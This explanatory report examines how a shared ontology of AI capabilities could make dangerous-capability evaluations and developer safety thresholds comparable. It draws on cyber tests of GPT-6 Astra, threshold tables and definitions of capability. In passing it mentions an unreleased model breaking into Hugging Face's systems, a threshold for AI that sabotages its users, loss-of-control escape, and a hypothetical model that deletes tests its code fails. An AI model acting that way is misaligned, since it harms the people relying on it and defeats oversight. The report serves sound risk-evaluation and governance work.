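# A shared ontology of AI capabilities for risk evaluation: how it could be built and governed

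## What is an ontology of AI capabilities, and what would it be for?

Biologists and computer scientists use the word "ontology" for a maintained set of defined terms for labeling data consistently. Each term has a stable identifier and stated relations to other terms. The best-known example is the Gene Ontology (GO), which research groups around the world use to record what genes do. An ontology of AI capabilities would serve the people who test AI models for dangerous abilities and the people who make rules based on those tests. It would give them shared definitions of what a model might be able to do and a record of the evidence that a particular model can do it.

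At present, two testers can both report that a model has "cyber capability" and mean different things. In 2026 the security company Irregular and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each tested how well GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could attack computer systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers, among other tests, 226 challenges on real, off-the-shelf software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them but none in the hardest grade, "Elite", while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, put its design through a security review and did not deliberately leave a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, broke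 through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Both results can be right, because Irregular tested the model against individual products and counted solved challenges, while AISI asked for a whole route through a network and counted completed attacks. Small details of setup also change what a success means. In one of Irregular's cases, the model took over a browser process, but the testers had disabled the browser's content sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a further exploit. Even the difficulty grades are a poor scale, because the model solved a larger share of the Hard challenges (39%) than of the Medium ones (30%).

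### Tests, policies and thresholds

Irregular and AISI were both running capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in a stated setup when the tester makes it try. (Researchers dispute what exactly "can" means here. A model's propensity, which is what it tends to do when it is free to act otherwise, is a separate matter.) The result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. In an older AISI test, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, models kept getting further as AISI raised their budget of tokens, the word fragments they read and write. AISI tested several models with up to 100 million tokens, and a tester who had stopped at 10 million would have reported them as less capable.

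These results matter because developers have tied consequences to them. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules for handling severe risks from its most capable models. A capability threshold is a described level of capability at which such a policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards or other action. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor every use of it as an agent. At the model's launch, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra does meet the threshold.

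Part of that threshold concerns attacks on "hardened" targets, as does Irregular's caveat, which points to the opposite conclusion. The two findings may well be compatible, since "fully hardened" could be a stricter standard than "hardened", but nobody can check without a shared definition.

### From word list to annotation database

Philosophers coined "ontology" in the 17th century for the study of what exists. Computer scientists adopted the word in the late 20th century, when they needed to specify which kinds of things a reasoning program should represent. In *Biomedical Ontologies*, Smith credits Tom Gruber with the first credible definition in this newer sense. Gruber described an ontology in 1993 as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". Smith objects that this leaves "conceptualization" unexplained, and instead describes an ontology as a taxonomy-like artefact whose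 structure suits both computers and people.

People use the word "ontology" loosely. In biomedicine, *War of Ontology Worlds* notes, experts apply it to anything from an unordered list of terms to a formal logical system. A plain word list is a set of agreed terms, with or without definitions. One example is the American Medical Association's codes for medical procedures. A taxonomy sorts terms under broader terms by a single relation, "is a kind of". In the International Classification of Diseases, for instance, breast cancer is a kind of malignant neoplasm.

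An ontology has further relations and distinguishes between them. Yargan and Jansen (2025), in *Terminological Resources for Biologically Inspired Design and Biomimetics*, use the heart to illustrate why this helps. A human heart is a kind of mammalian heart, whereas the wall of a mammalian heart is a part of one. If a program's data records only that "wall" is listed somewhere under "heart", the program will count walls as hearts.

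Facts about particular patients, proteins or models are kept outside the ontology, in a database of annotations. Each annotation links one thing to one term and cites a source. "Protein X has protein kinase activity, as a direct assay in this paper showed" is an annotation. For AI, the ontology would define "finding an unknown flaw in a database server", and an annotation would record that Irregular saw GPT-6 Astra do it. Two laboratories could then use the same term and still disagree about what the model can do.

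### How the Gene Ontology works

GO began from the observation that similar genes often do the same job in different organisms. Biologists working on yeast, flies and mice needed a common vocabulary to compare them, as Gaudet, Škunca and colleagues (2017), in *Primer on the Gene Ontology*, explain. Its terms fall into three branches, or aspects:

- A *molecular function* is an activity that a gene product (the protein or RNA that a cell makes from a gene) can carry out. Protein kinase activity, the attaching of phosphate groups to proteins, is one.
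- A *biological process* is a larger programme that several such activities accomplish together, such as DNA repair.
- A *cellular component* is a place in the cell where the activity happens, such as the mitochondrion, or a stable complex of which the gene product is a part.

*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 10,155 function terms, 25,699 process terms and 4,052 component terms. Each term in Gene Ontology must have an identifier (GO:0005739 for the mitochondrion), a name, an aspect and a written definition with its source. Every term except the three at the top must also have an is_a relation to a broader term.

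The relation is_a means "is a subtype of". For example, DNA-binding transcription factor activity is_a transcription regulator activity. A term can have more than one parent. Hexose biosynthetic process is a subtype of both hexose metabolic process and monosaccharide biosynthetic process. The relation part_of links a step to a larger whole and, unlike is_a, can link terms from different aspects. For example, the function cyclin-dependent protein kinase activity is part_of the process regulation of cell cycle.

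Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations* specifies that each annotation needs at least a gene product, a term, a reference (usually a published paper) and an evidence code, a standard label for the kind of evidence behind the claim. Aleksander and colleagues report that by July 2025 the database held 1,135,364 annotations with experimental support, from more than 185,000 papers.

Curators, the trained people who write these annotations, record only the most specific term that the evidence supports. Software fills in the rest using an inheritance rule called the "true path rule". For example, a protein that has protein kinase activity also has enzyme activity, because the first is a subtype of the second. *Hierarchical Ensemble Methods for Protein Function Prediction* explains that positive annotations pass only to broader terms, since an enzyme need not be a kinase, while negative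 annotations pass only to narrower ones. A protein without protein kinase activity cannot have protein tyrosine kinase activity, but it may be another kind of enzyme.

A blank entry doesn't show whether a model has a capability. Gene Ontology works on an "open-world assumption", under which a missing annotation may mean only that nobody has recorded the fact yet. Its curators write NOT only when an experiment has demonstrated that the gene product cannot carry out the activity, or when its sequence has visibly lost something essential. A negative or inconclusive result is not enough. The same caution would suit AI models, which can fail a test because the tester's token budget ran out.

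### A toy ontology of software testing

Six terms from a harmless domain are enough to show how an ontology of capabilities works. Each definition names the broader term and adds what distinguishes the narrower one. Smith traces this pattern to Aristotle (a human being is a rational animal).

| Identifier | Term | Definition | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOY:1 | quality-assurance task | A task whose aim is to find or remove faults in a program | top term |
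| TOY:2 | writing a test | A quality-assurance task that produces code to check a program's behaviour | is_a TOY:1 |
| TOY:3 | writing a reproduction test | Writing a test that fails because of a reported bug, as a step in resolving that bug | is_a TOY:2; part_of TOY:6 |
| TOY:4 | writing a load test | Writing a test that checks a program under many simultaneous requests | is_a TOY:2 |
| TOY:5 | locating a fault | A quality-assurance task that finds the code behind a reported bug, as a step in resolving that bug | is_a TOY:1; part_of TOY:6 |
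| TOY:6 | resolving a reported bug | A quality-assurance task that starts from a user's report and ends with a corrected program | is_a TOY:1 |

In an imaginary example, a laboratory gives a model called Heron a code editor and half an hour per bug, and Heron writes valid reproduction tests for 41 of 50 reported bugs. A curator annotates Heron, in that setup, to TOY:3 and cites the laboratory's report.

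From this a program can correctly infer that Heron can write a test (TOY:2), because a reproduction test is a test. But this means only that Heron can write at least one kind of test, and it may be completely unable to write load tests. Each step up the hierarchy loses information in this way, so a bare report of "cyber capability" can be true of two models whose specific capabilities have almost nothing in common.

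Suppose the program follows the other relation, part_of, and infers that Heron can resolve a reported bug (TOY:6). This inference is invalid because Heron might write a perfect reproduction test for every bug and never find the faulty code. GO lets positive annotations pass up through part_of as well as is_a, but it records a gene product as "involved in" the larger process, and a protein that performs one step of a pathway is involved in that pathway. A capability ontology that copied GO's rule unchanged would infer from a system's ability to do one step that it can do the whole task.

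The same mistake would be serious for a risk evaluator assessing cyberattacks instead of bug reports. On Irregular's short, self-contained tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in two domains, network attack simulation and vulnerability research, and 52% in the third, evading detection. It averaged 59% on scenarios that required a full attack from start to finish. Nobody could have predicted the 59% from the 100% scores, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ in more than length.

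### What a risk evaluator would use it for

The most immediate use is comparing results. If Irregular and AISI had annotated their findings with defined terms, a reader would see at once that one finding concerned flaws in single products and the other a route through a network. Terms alone would not be enough. GO's function terms deliberately leave out where, when and in what context an activity takes place, but context accounts for much of the difference between results for AI models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about misuse, where testers often want to measure uplift, or how much a model improves what a given person can achieve over a stated baseline. Those results depend on the tools in the laboratory, the participants' experience with AI and the time they have. The paper argues that results can't be compared across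 experiments if the assumed attacker is left unspecified. An annotation for a model would therefore need fields for the setup, the elicitation and the assumed user. The paper also argues that testers can describe threats in a standard form without agreeing about them, and that doing so makes their disagreements visible. This applies to an ontology as well.

An ontology could also show what nobody has tested. GO's maintainers can measure their coverage. According to Aleksander and colleagues, 84% of human protein-coding genes have at least one annotation in GO's reviewed set, and 47% have annotations in all three aspects; for archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, average coverage is 35%. A grid of AI models against capability terms would similarly show untested combinations as empty cells. But a genome supplies a fairly definite list of genes, and no such list exists for AI capabilities,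 so the grid would miss any dangerous capability that nobody had named.

An evaluator would also want to trace claims to their source. Readers often learn of a result second-hand, as when Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported for the technology press that OpenAI's newer model had solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. Qualifications tend to get lost when such a figure is repeated, and they matter here because AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment. An annotation would keep the figure, the setup and the original report together. GO's automatic checks enforce something similar by requiring at least one reference for every annotation and forbidding annotations that rest on retracted papers. Its maintainers also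 archive each dated release and ask researchers to cite the one they used so that others can repeat the analysis.

Finally, developers and legislators could state thresholds in common terms. A policy might cite the identifier of a defined capability, then add the setup and the level of success that trigger action. If OpenAI's Critical threshold and Irregular's caveat used the same defined term for a hardened target, a reader could see whether they conflict. Each developer or legislature would still have to judge how much risk is acceptable, and so how many such targets a model must break before safeguards tighten.

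## How do dangerous-capability thresholds differ between developers and laws today?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published capability thresholds for much the same dangers, but the thresholds differ in almost every part: what the model must be able to do, whom it must help, what that person could have done without it, how much help counts, and what the company must then do. Lawmakers in California and the drafters of the EU's code of practice have not settled these differences, because they mostly require developers to define their own thresholds.

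### The policies in force

At the most general level, developers agree on using capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve policies from companies as different as Amazon, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Naver, and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions of their policies used in the comparison (2.2 and 3.0, respectively).

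As of early December 2026, the latest versions appear to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), in effect since 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (2026), published on 17 April.

OpenAI's thresholds are probably still those in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promised more vaguely to "evolve" it. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.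 OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still sorts its evaluations under the old High and Critical thresholds, so the rewrite is probably not out yet.

### Biology and chemistry

All three companies have thresholds for a model's ability to help people make chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons (the four are usually abbreviated as CBRN).

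| Threshold | Task | Actor helped | Baseline | Level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables the novice to succeed | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle with no human involved | An expert, or nobody | None stated | The model makes it possible | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
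| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | People with, for example, an undergraduate science or engineering degree | None stated | "Significantly help" | Keep or improve existing protections |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Developing and deploying a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | The model replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Extend those protections to more uses; warn policymakers of likely routes |
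| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | A CBRN attack in the company's reference scenarios | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Stronger security for the model; a safety case before release |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their less skilled actor by education, while Google DeepMind describes its actor by resources. The policies would therefore classify a rich amateur or a microbiologist with no money differently. The two educational descriptions also differ, since a computer science graduate has the kind of degree that Anthropic gives as an example but may lack the "relevant" background in OpenAI's definition. If a trial recruited computer scientists and the model failed to help them, the result would be evidence that the model is below Anthropic's threshold. It wouldn't show whether the model is below OpenAI's, because people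 who had studied biology might have done better with the same model.

The baselines for measuring uplift also differ. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so it is close to Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons includes GPT-4. A model that offered exactly the same help as GPT-4 would therefore provide some uplift over OpenAI's baseline but none over Anthropic's. Testers would also struggle to recreate any of these baselines now, because volunteers have years of practice using chatbots.

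Google DeepMind's threshold differs in kind because it is defined by expected harm, which depends on both the likelihood and the severity of an attack. Applying it requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed, and how many of those would have succeeded without the model. Laboratory tests can inform that estimate but can't replace it. In principle, the same model could cross the threshold later without any change in its abilities, because more people had begun to attempt attacks.

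### Cyberattacks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have cyber thresholds, but Anthropic's current policy does not, so a cyber result alone would not cross any threshold in it. Anthropic can still discuss cyber risks in its regular risk reports, which must cover the listed threats but can include others.

| Threshold | Task | Actor helped | Baseline | Level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Attacking "reasonably hardened" targets from start to finish, or finding and exploiting operationally relevant flaws | Not specified | Existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Automation that removes those bottlenecks | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release |
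| OpenAI, Critical | Developing zero-day exploits for hardened critical systems, or inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a high-level goal | None stated | Working exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" systems, or a complete attack | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "High impact" cyberattacks | Not specified | No generative AI | Enough uplift for additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Stronger security for the model; a safety case before release |

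(A zero-day exploit is a way to attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)

A tester can run the tasks in OpenAI's Critical threshold more or less directly. If a model breaks through a simulated network such as AISI's Zero Energy without help, that is direct evidence on the part of the threshold about complete attacks. Under Google DeepMind's threshold, the same result would be one input to an estimate of harm. The company would also have to estimate which attackers would use the model, what they could do without it, and how quickly defenders would respond. Two companies could therefore accept the same test result and reach different conclusions about whether a model had crossed their thresholds.

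Google DeepMind and OpenAI also disagree about how much security cyber capabilities call for. Google DeepMind does not recommend higher security, which can hinder innovation, for models at its cyber threshold. One reason it gives is that it expects defenders to automate their work too. OpenAI applied the strict security it required for Astra to all its other cyber-related work.

OpenAI's wording also varies between documents. Its threshold concerns exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. When the company announced in September that Astra had met the threshold, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* paraphrased this as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many "well-protected systems". The paraphrase omits the severity levels and doesn't describe the systems as "critical". It also replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step",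 which sounds like a lower bar. This is most likely just a simplification for a general audience, but an outside reader can't be sure.

### AI research and development

The companies worry about AI that speeds up AI research because it could bring every other danger forward before anyone has prepared.

| Threshold | Task | Actor helped | Baseline | Level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Assisting with AI research | Every OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | As much help as a very capable mid-career research engineer for each of them | Security controls |
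| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automating AI research | Nobody | The pace of progress in 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Replacing the company's researchers, or dramatically accelerating progress | Anthropic as a whole | The pace expected, and the fastest sustained pace seen, without significant help from AI | Replacement of all research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or double the pace | Ambitious security projects; logging and analysis of all critical development work; externally reviewed risk reports |
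| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Accelerating AI development | Not specified | Historical rates of progress | "Substantially" faster progress | Security level 3; a safety case before release and high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Doing the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | Nobody | The team's own work and cost | Full automation at roughly comparable cost | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it; a safety case as above |

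All three companies define their thresholds relative to their own staff or progress, so the thresholds are hard to use elsewhere. An outside tester would need considerable access to Anthropic to find out whether a model could replace its researchers. The cost conditions also differ. A model that did all the work at four times the cost of the humans would satisfy Anthropic's condition but probably fail Google DeepMind's.

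To see how far apart the thresholds are, suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the software-testing example, wants to know where it would stand under each policy. In 2024 and for several model generations before that, when AI contributed little to research, the company's progress amounted to a ninefold gain each year. This figure comes from an illustration in Anthropic's policy, which multiplies a threefold increase in computing power by a threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency. After researchers start using Heron, the gain over twelve months is 729-fold. Because yearly gains multiply, this equals three years of progress at the earlier rate (9 × 9 × 9 = 729).

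- Anthropic's line is double the pace, or two years' progress in one (9² = 81-fold). Heron's developer is well past it. If automation plausibly explains the change and the trend points to further acceleration, the company has crossed the threshold.
- OpenAI's Critical line, on the measure of pace, is five times the 2024 rate. Kept up for a year, that would be a 59,049-fold gain (9⁵). Heron's developer falls far short, though Heron could still qualify by being a superhuman research agent.
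- Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold requires "substantially" faster progress. Tripling the pace probably counts, but the threshold has no number to check it against.

Suppose the company has only run an experiment, in which engineers with Heron finished their tasks in half the usual time. This result is somewhat relevant to OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns how much a model helps each researcher. It can't be compared with Anthropic's threshold because, as Anthropic notes, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power, for example, and may spend the time they save waiting for it. Converting one measure into the other would require a reliable model of how research labour turns into progress, and there is no agreed model.

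Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it had to decide whether steady progress that would have slowed sharply without AI would cross the threshold. It decided that it would not, because the trend might simply continue. Anthropic is therefore comparing present progress with past progress. For weapons, the companies compare what a person can do with the model to what the same person could have done without it. If curators recorded a "baseline" for each result, they would have to distinguish between these two meanings.

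Some thresholds also depend on how a model is used. A model reaches Google DeepMind's acceleration level only if somebody "has used" it to accelerate AI development, so a model that could do this but has not been used for it does not qualify. Anthropic also has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that might sabotage the people who rely on them. It applies to models that are heavily relied on, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate capacity for subterfuge. A capability ontology could cover the capacity for subterfuge, but reliance and access belong in a record of how the company uses the model.

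### What happens at the threshold

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the release of a model at High, and at Critical it also requires them for development to continue. Google DeepMind's process is more gradual. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels and assesses a model more closely when it reaches one. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, the company prepares a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal body must agree. The recommended security level is not binding, since Google DeepMind can judge its security adequate on other grounds, such as whether it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

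Anthropic now commits itself to less at each threshold than it once did. Its first policy promised a pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Since February 2026 the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it clearly leads the field and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and it would consider a pause in others.

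"The model crossed the threshold" can mean that work must stop, that an internal body must approve a release, or that the company should continue under its existing protections. Companies also have more reason to dispute a finding when the consequences for them are worse, which makes their statements about thresholds harder to trust.

For security, though, the companies already share a scale. RAND, a research organization, published levels for how well a developer protects its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind cite these levels, so a reader can see that they disagree. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need something close to level 4. Google DeepMind recommends "2+" for its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threshold, though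 the comparison is rough because that threshold concerns less well-resourced actors. The comparison is also limited because "2+" is Google DeepMind's own addition to the scale, and the company follows RAND's security goals rather than the concrete measures RAND lists for each level.

### What the laws leave open

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of a few kinds of conduct:

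- expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the model's developer or user.

The law sets its own baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This baseline is closest to Google DeepMind's.

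Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. The law doesn't say where the thresholds should be or require companies to use its definition of catastrophe in their own policies. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition but would fall well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

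The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must define their own measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, and explain which tiers they consider acceptable. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for two of the four risks, cyber offence and manipulation. Neither the code nor SB 53 lists faster AI research as a harm in its own right, although all three companies have a threshold for it.

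Developers handle the mismatch differently. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. This is convenient for the company, but readers can't tell which law's definition applies.

GovAI notes that company policies served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This helps explain why the laws are so open. Lawmakers kept the policies' general form, in which a developer sets thresholds and explains its safeguards, and did not replace the companies' definitions with their own.

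### Should the definitions stay different?

The best reason to keep different definitions is that nobody yet knows the right ones. Anthropic writes that it can't say in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It dropped its fixed lists of required safeguards for future models because it found them too rigid. It changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in April and July. If all developers had shared those definitions through a standards body, the corrections might have taken years, and every developer would have used the flawed versions in the meantime. Separate policies also let developers experiment, as Google DeepMind did in April 2026 when it added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant but not severe risks without having to persuade anyone else.

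Companies also release different products to different people. Google DeepMind considers the scope of a release when it judges the remaining risk, and a small private release may need fewer safeguards than a public one. This is a good reason for companies to act differently at a threshold, but a weaker reason to define the capability differently, since a model has the same abilities whoever has access to it.

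The case for common definitions is strongest where the companies' own policies depend on them. Google DeepMind may consider whether a competitor's public model has reached the same capability level with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add less risk. This requires placing the competitor's model on Google DeepMind's scale. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety, and to delay its own work until it does, if there is strong evidence that all competitors with "highly capable" models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk. A model counts as "highly capable" if it passes Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which refers to Anthropic's own scientists and engineers. Anthropic can't keep this promise precisely until someone translates the threshold into terms that apply to other companies.

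Both companies also argue that some protections, including Google DeepMind's recommended security levels, do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. An industry can only adopt a rule such as "level 4 security for models that can automate AI research" if its members agree on which models those are. Anthropic concedes that under its flexible approach, developers may have very different views of what a good risk assessment is. It would like third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, and governments to harmonize their standards of evidence.

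OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments for "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a further proposal for successive thresholds that would apply to several developers at once. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Developers can compute perplexity without first agreeing on what "hardened" or "novice" means, but for the same reason, it wouldn't show whether a model can break into a hardened network. The proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold.

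The two sides are mostly arguing about different parts of a threshold. The need to experiment and the variety of products are good reasons for each company to choose its own level and response, but not for a developer and its tester to define "hardened" differently, or for an uplift trial to leave its baseline unstated. With shared definitions of the task, the actor and the baseline, Anthropic could still set its threshold at double the pace of progress and OpenAI at five times, and everyone could see the difference. AI research is the hardest case because the companies don't even agree on what to measure. An ontology would need separate terms for helping researchers, replacing them and accelerating progress, at least until someone can show how one leads to another.

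## What should count as one capability?

An ontology needs a rule for what counts as one capability before anyone can write a term for replacing AI researchers or breaking into a hardened network. The most workable rule is probably that a capability is a kind of activity, with a stated condition for success, that a stated bearer can carry out when it tries. The bearer might be a model with certain tools or a person using a model. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed other rules, and the choice matters even in harmless cases such as Heron, the imaginary model that wrote valid reproduction tests for 41 of 50 reported bugs.

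### Useful dispositions and successful attempts

Ontology builders can start from an existing definition of "capability", which draws on Basic Formal Ontology (BFO). BFO is a very general ontology, with categories such as "object" and "process", that many specialised ontologies build on. One of its categories is the disposition, a potential that a thing has because of its physical make-up, such as a glass's disposition to shatter when struck. A function is a disposition that explains why its bearer exists, as a water pump exists to pump water. *Capabilities*, by Merrell, Limbaugh and colleagues, places capabilities between dispositions and functions. It defines a capability as a disposition that some organism or group has, or once had, an interest in seeing realised. A flat-head screwdriver's function is to drive screws, but it also has the capability to open paint cans.

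On this account, Heron (strictly, the computer running it) has the capability to write reproduction tests, because programmers want such tests. Heron would still have this capability if it succeeded only once in 50 tries, since capabilities come in degrees and the definition sets no minimum. Merrell and colleagues accept that a tumour has the capability to kill a person whose enemies want that person dead, so an attacker's interest is enough for a dangerous capability to count.

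Almost anything counts as a capability under this definition. If Heron has a habit of deleting tests that its code fails, that habit is a disposition, and it counts as a capability if a saboteur wants it. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. Its proposers don't yet recommend adding it to BFO and have asked users for criticism.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) draws on philosophers' work on human abilities to propose that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A model counts as trying to add, even if it has no intentions, when adding is the best explanation of its output. Changing the question tests this, because changes that matter for addition should change the answer and other changes shouldn't. A model that answers "57" to "What is 23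 + 34?" should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the user has told the model to output 57 whatever the question, it will still output 57 when the numbers change, so its correct answer to the original question is no evidence that it can add.

Suppose Heron copied six of its 41 valid tests from public code in its training data, and four of its nine failures were refusals. Harding and Sharadin's protocol discards all ten cases because Heron wasn't attempting the task in any of them. This leaves 35 successes in 40 attempts, or 88% instead of 82%. The tester then repeats the test in other setups, and one setup in which Heron reliably succeeds is enough to show the capability. The protocol requires the tester to fix the criterion for an attempt in advance, because a tester could otherwise dismiss awkward failures as non-attempts.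 The criterion also needs adapting for long outputs. If someone rewords a bug report, Heron may write different code that checks the same behaviour, so the tester should compare what the tests check.

Philosophers know a counterexample to accounts of this kind. Suppose Heron's developer trained it not to write tests, so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try. Perhaps Heron would still succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can write tests. One fix is to require that the model could, in practice, do something that would lead to success. Who holds the model's weights matters a lot for risk evaluation, because anyone who has them can retrain the model. Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained version as a new model, though they count success after a little retraining as indirect evidence about the original.

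The conditional account is more useful to risk evaluators because it specifies what to test, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts it. The account's weakness is that, to show a model can't do something, a tester would have to rule out every setup in which the model might succeed.

### Tasks, scores, knowledge, propensities and risks

A task is something a tester sets, such as Heron's 50 bugs. If curators defined the capability as success on those bugs, a second laboratory with different bugs would by definition measure a different capability, and nobody could combine the results.

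Benchmark scores can overstate or understate a model's capability. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and did worse once researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts failed. GPT-4's coding score, by contrast, fell because the model had begun to format its code differently. Scores also stop distinguishing between models once all of them get nearly everything right, even when their capabilities still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the full transcripts of such tests still contained information about capability, which in some domains lay in the models' reasoning and use of tools.

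Knowledge is easier to test than capability, but it is not a reliable substitute. A model could correctly answer every multiple-choice question about reproduction tests and still write tests that don't run. *Modeling of Skills, Abilities, Competences, and Related Dispositions in the Occupation Ontology*, by Wilson, Diller and colleagues, defines knowledge as true belief with a strong basis, and a skill as a capability that comes from training or experience. Near-synonyms can also easily enter a vocabulary. The paper notes that O*NET, a US government database of occupations, lists "reading comprehension" as a skill and "written comprehension" as an ability, with almost the same definition.

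To separate propensities from capabilities, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use mathematics from psychological testing. In the standard formula, a model with capability θ that faces a task of difficulty b succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply the probability changes near b. When θ equals b, the model succeeds half the time, and more capability always helps. More of a propensity can hurt. Take a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a reckless agent picks the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the $10. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower and an upper limit, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one. The result is a hill, with the best propensities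 in the middle. Without the upper limit, the formula reduces to the one for capability.

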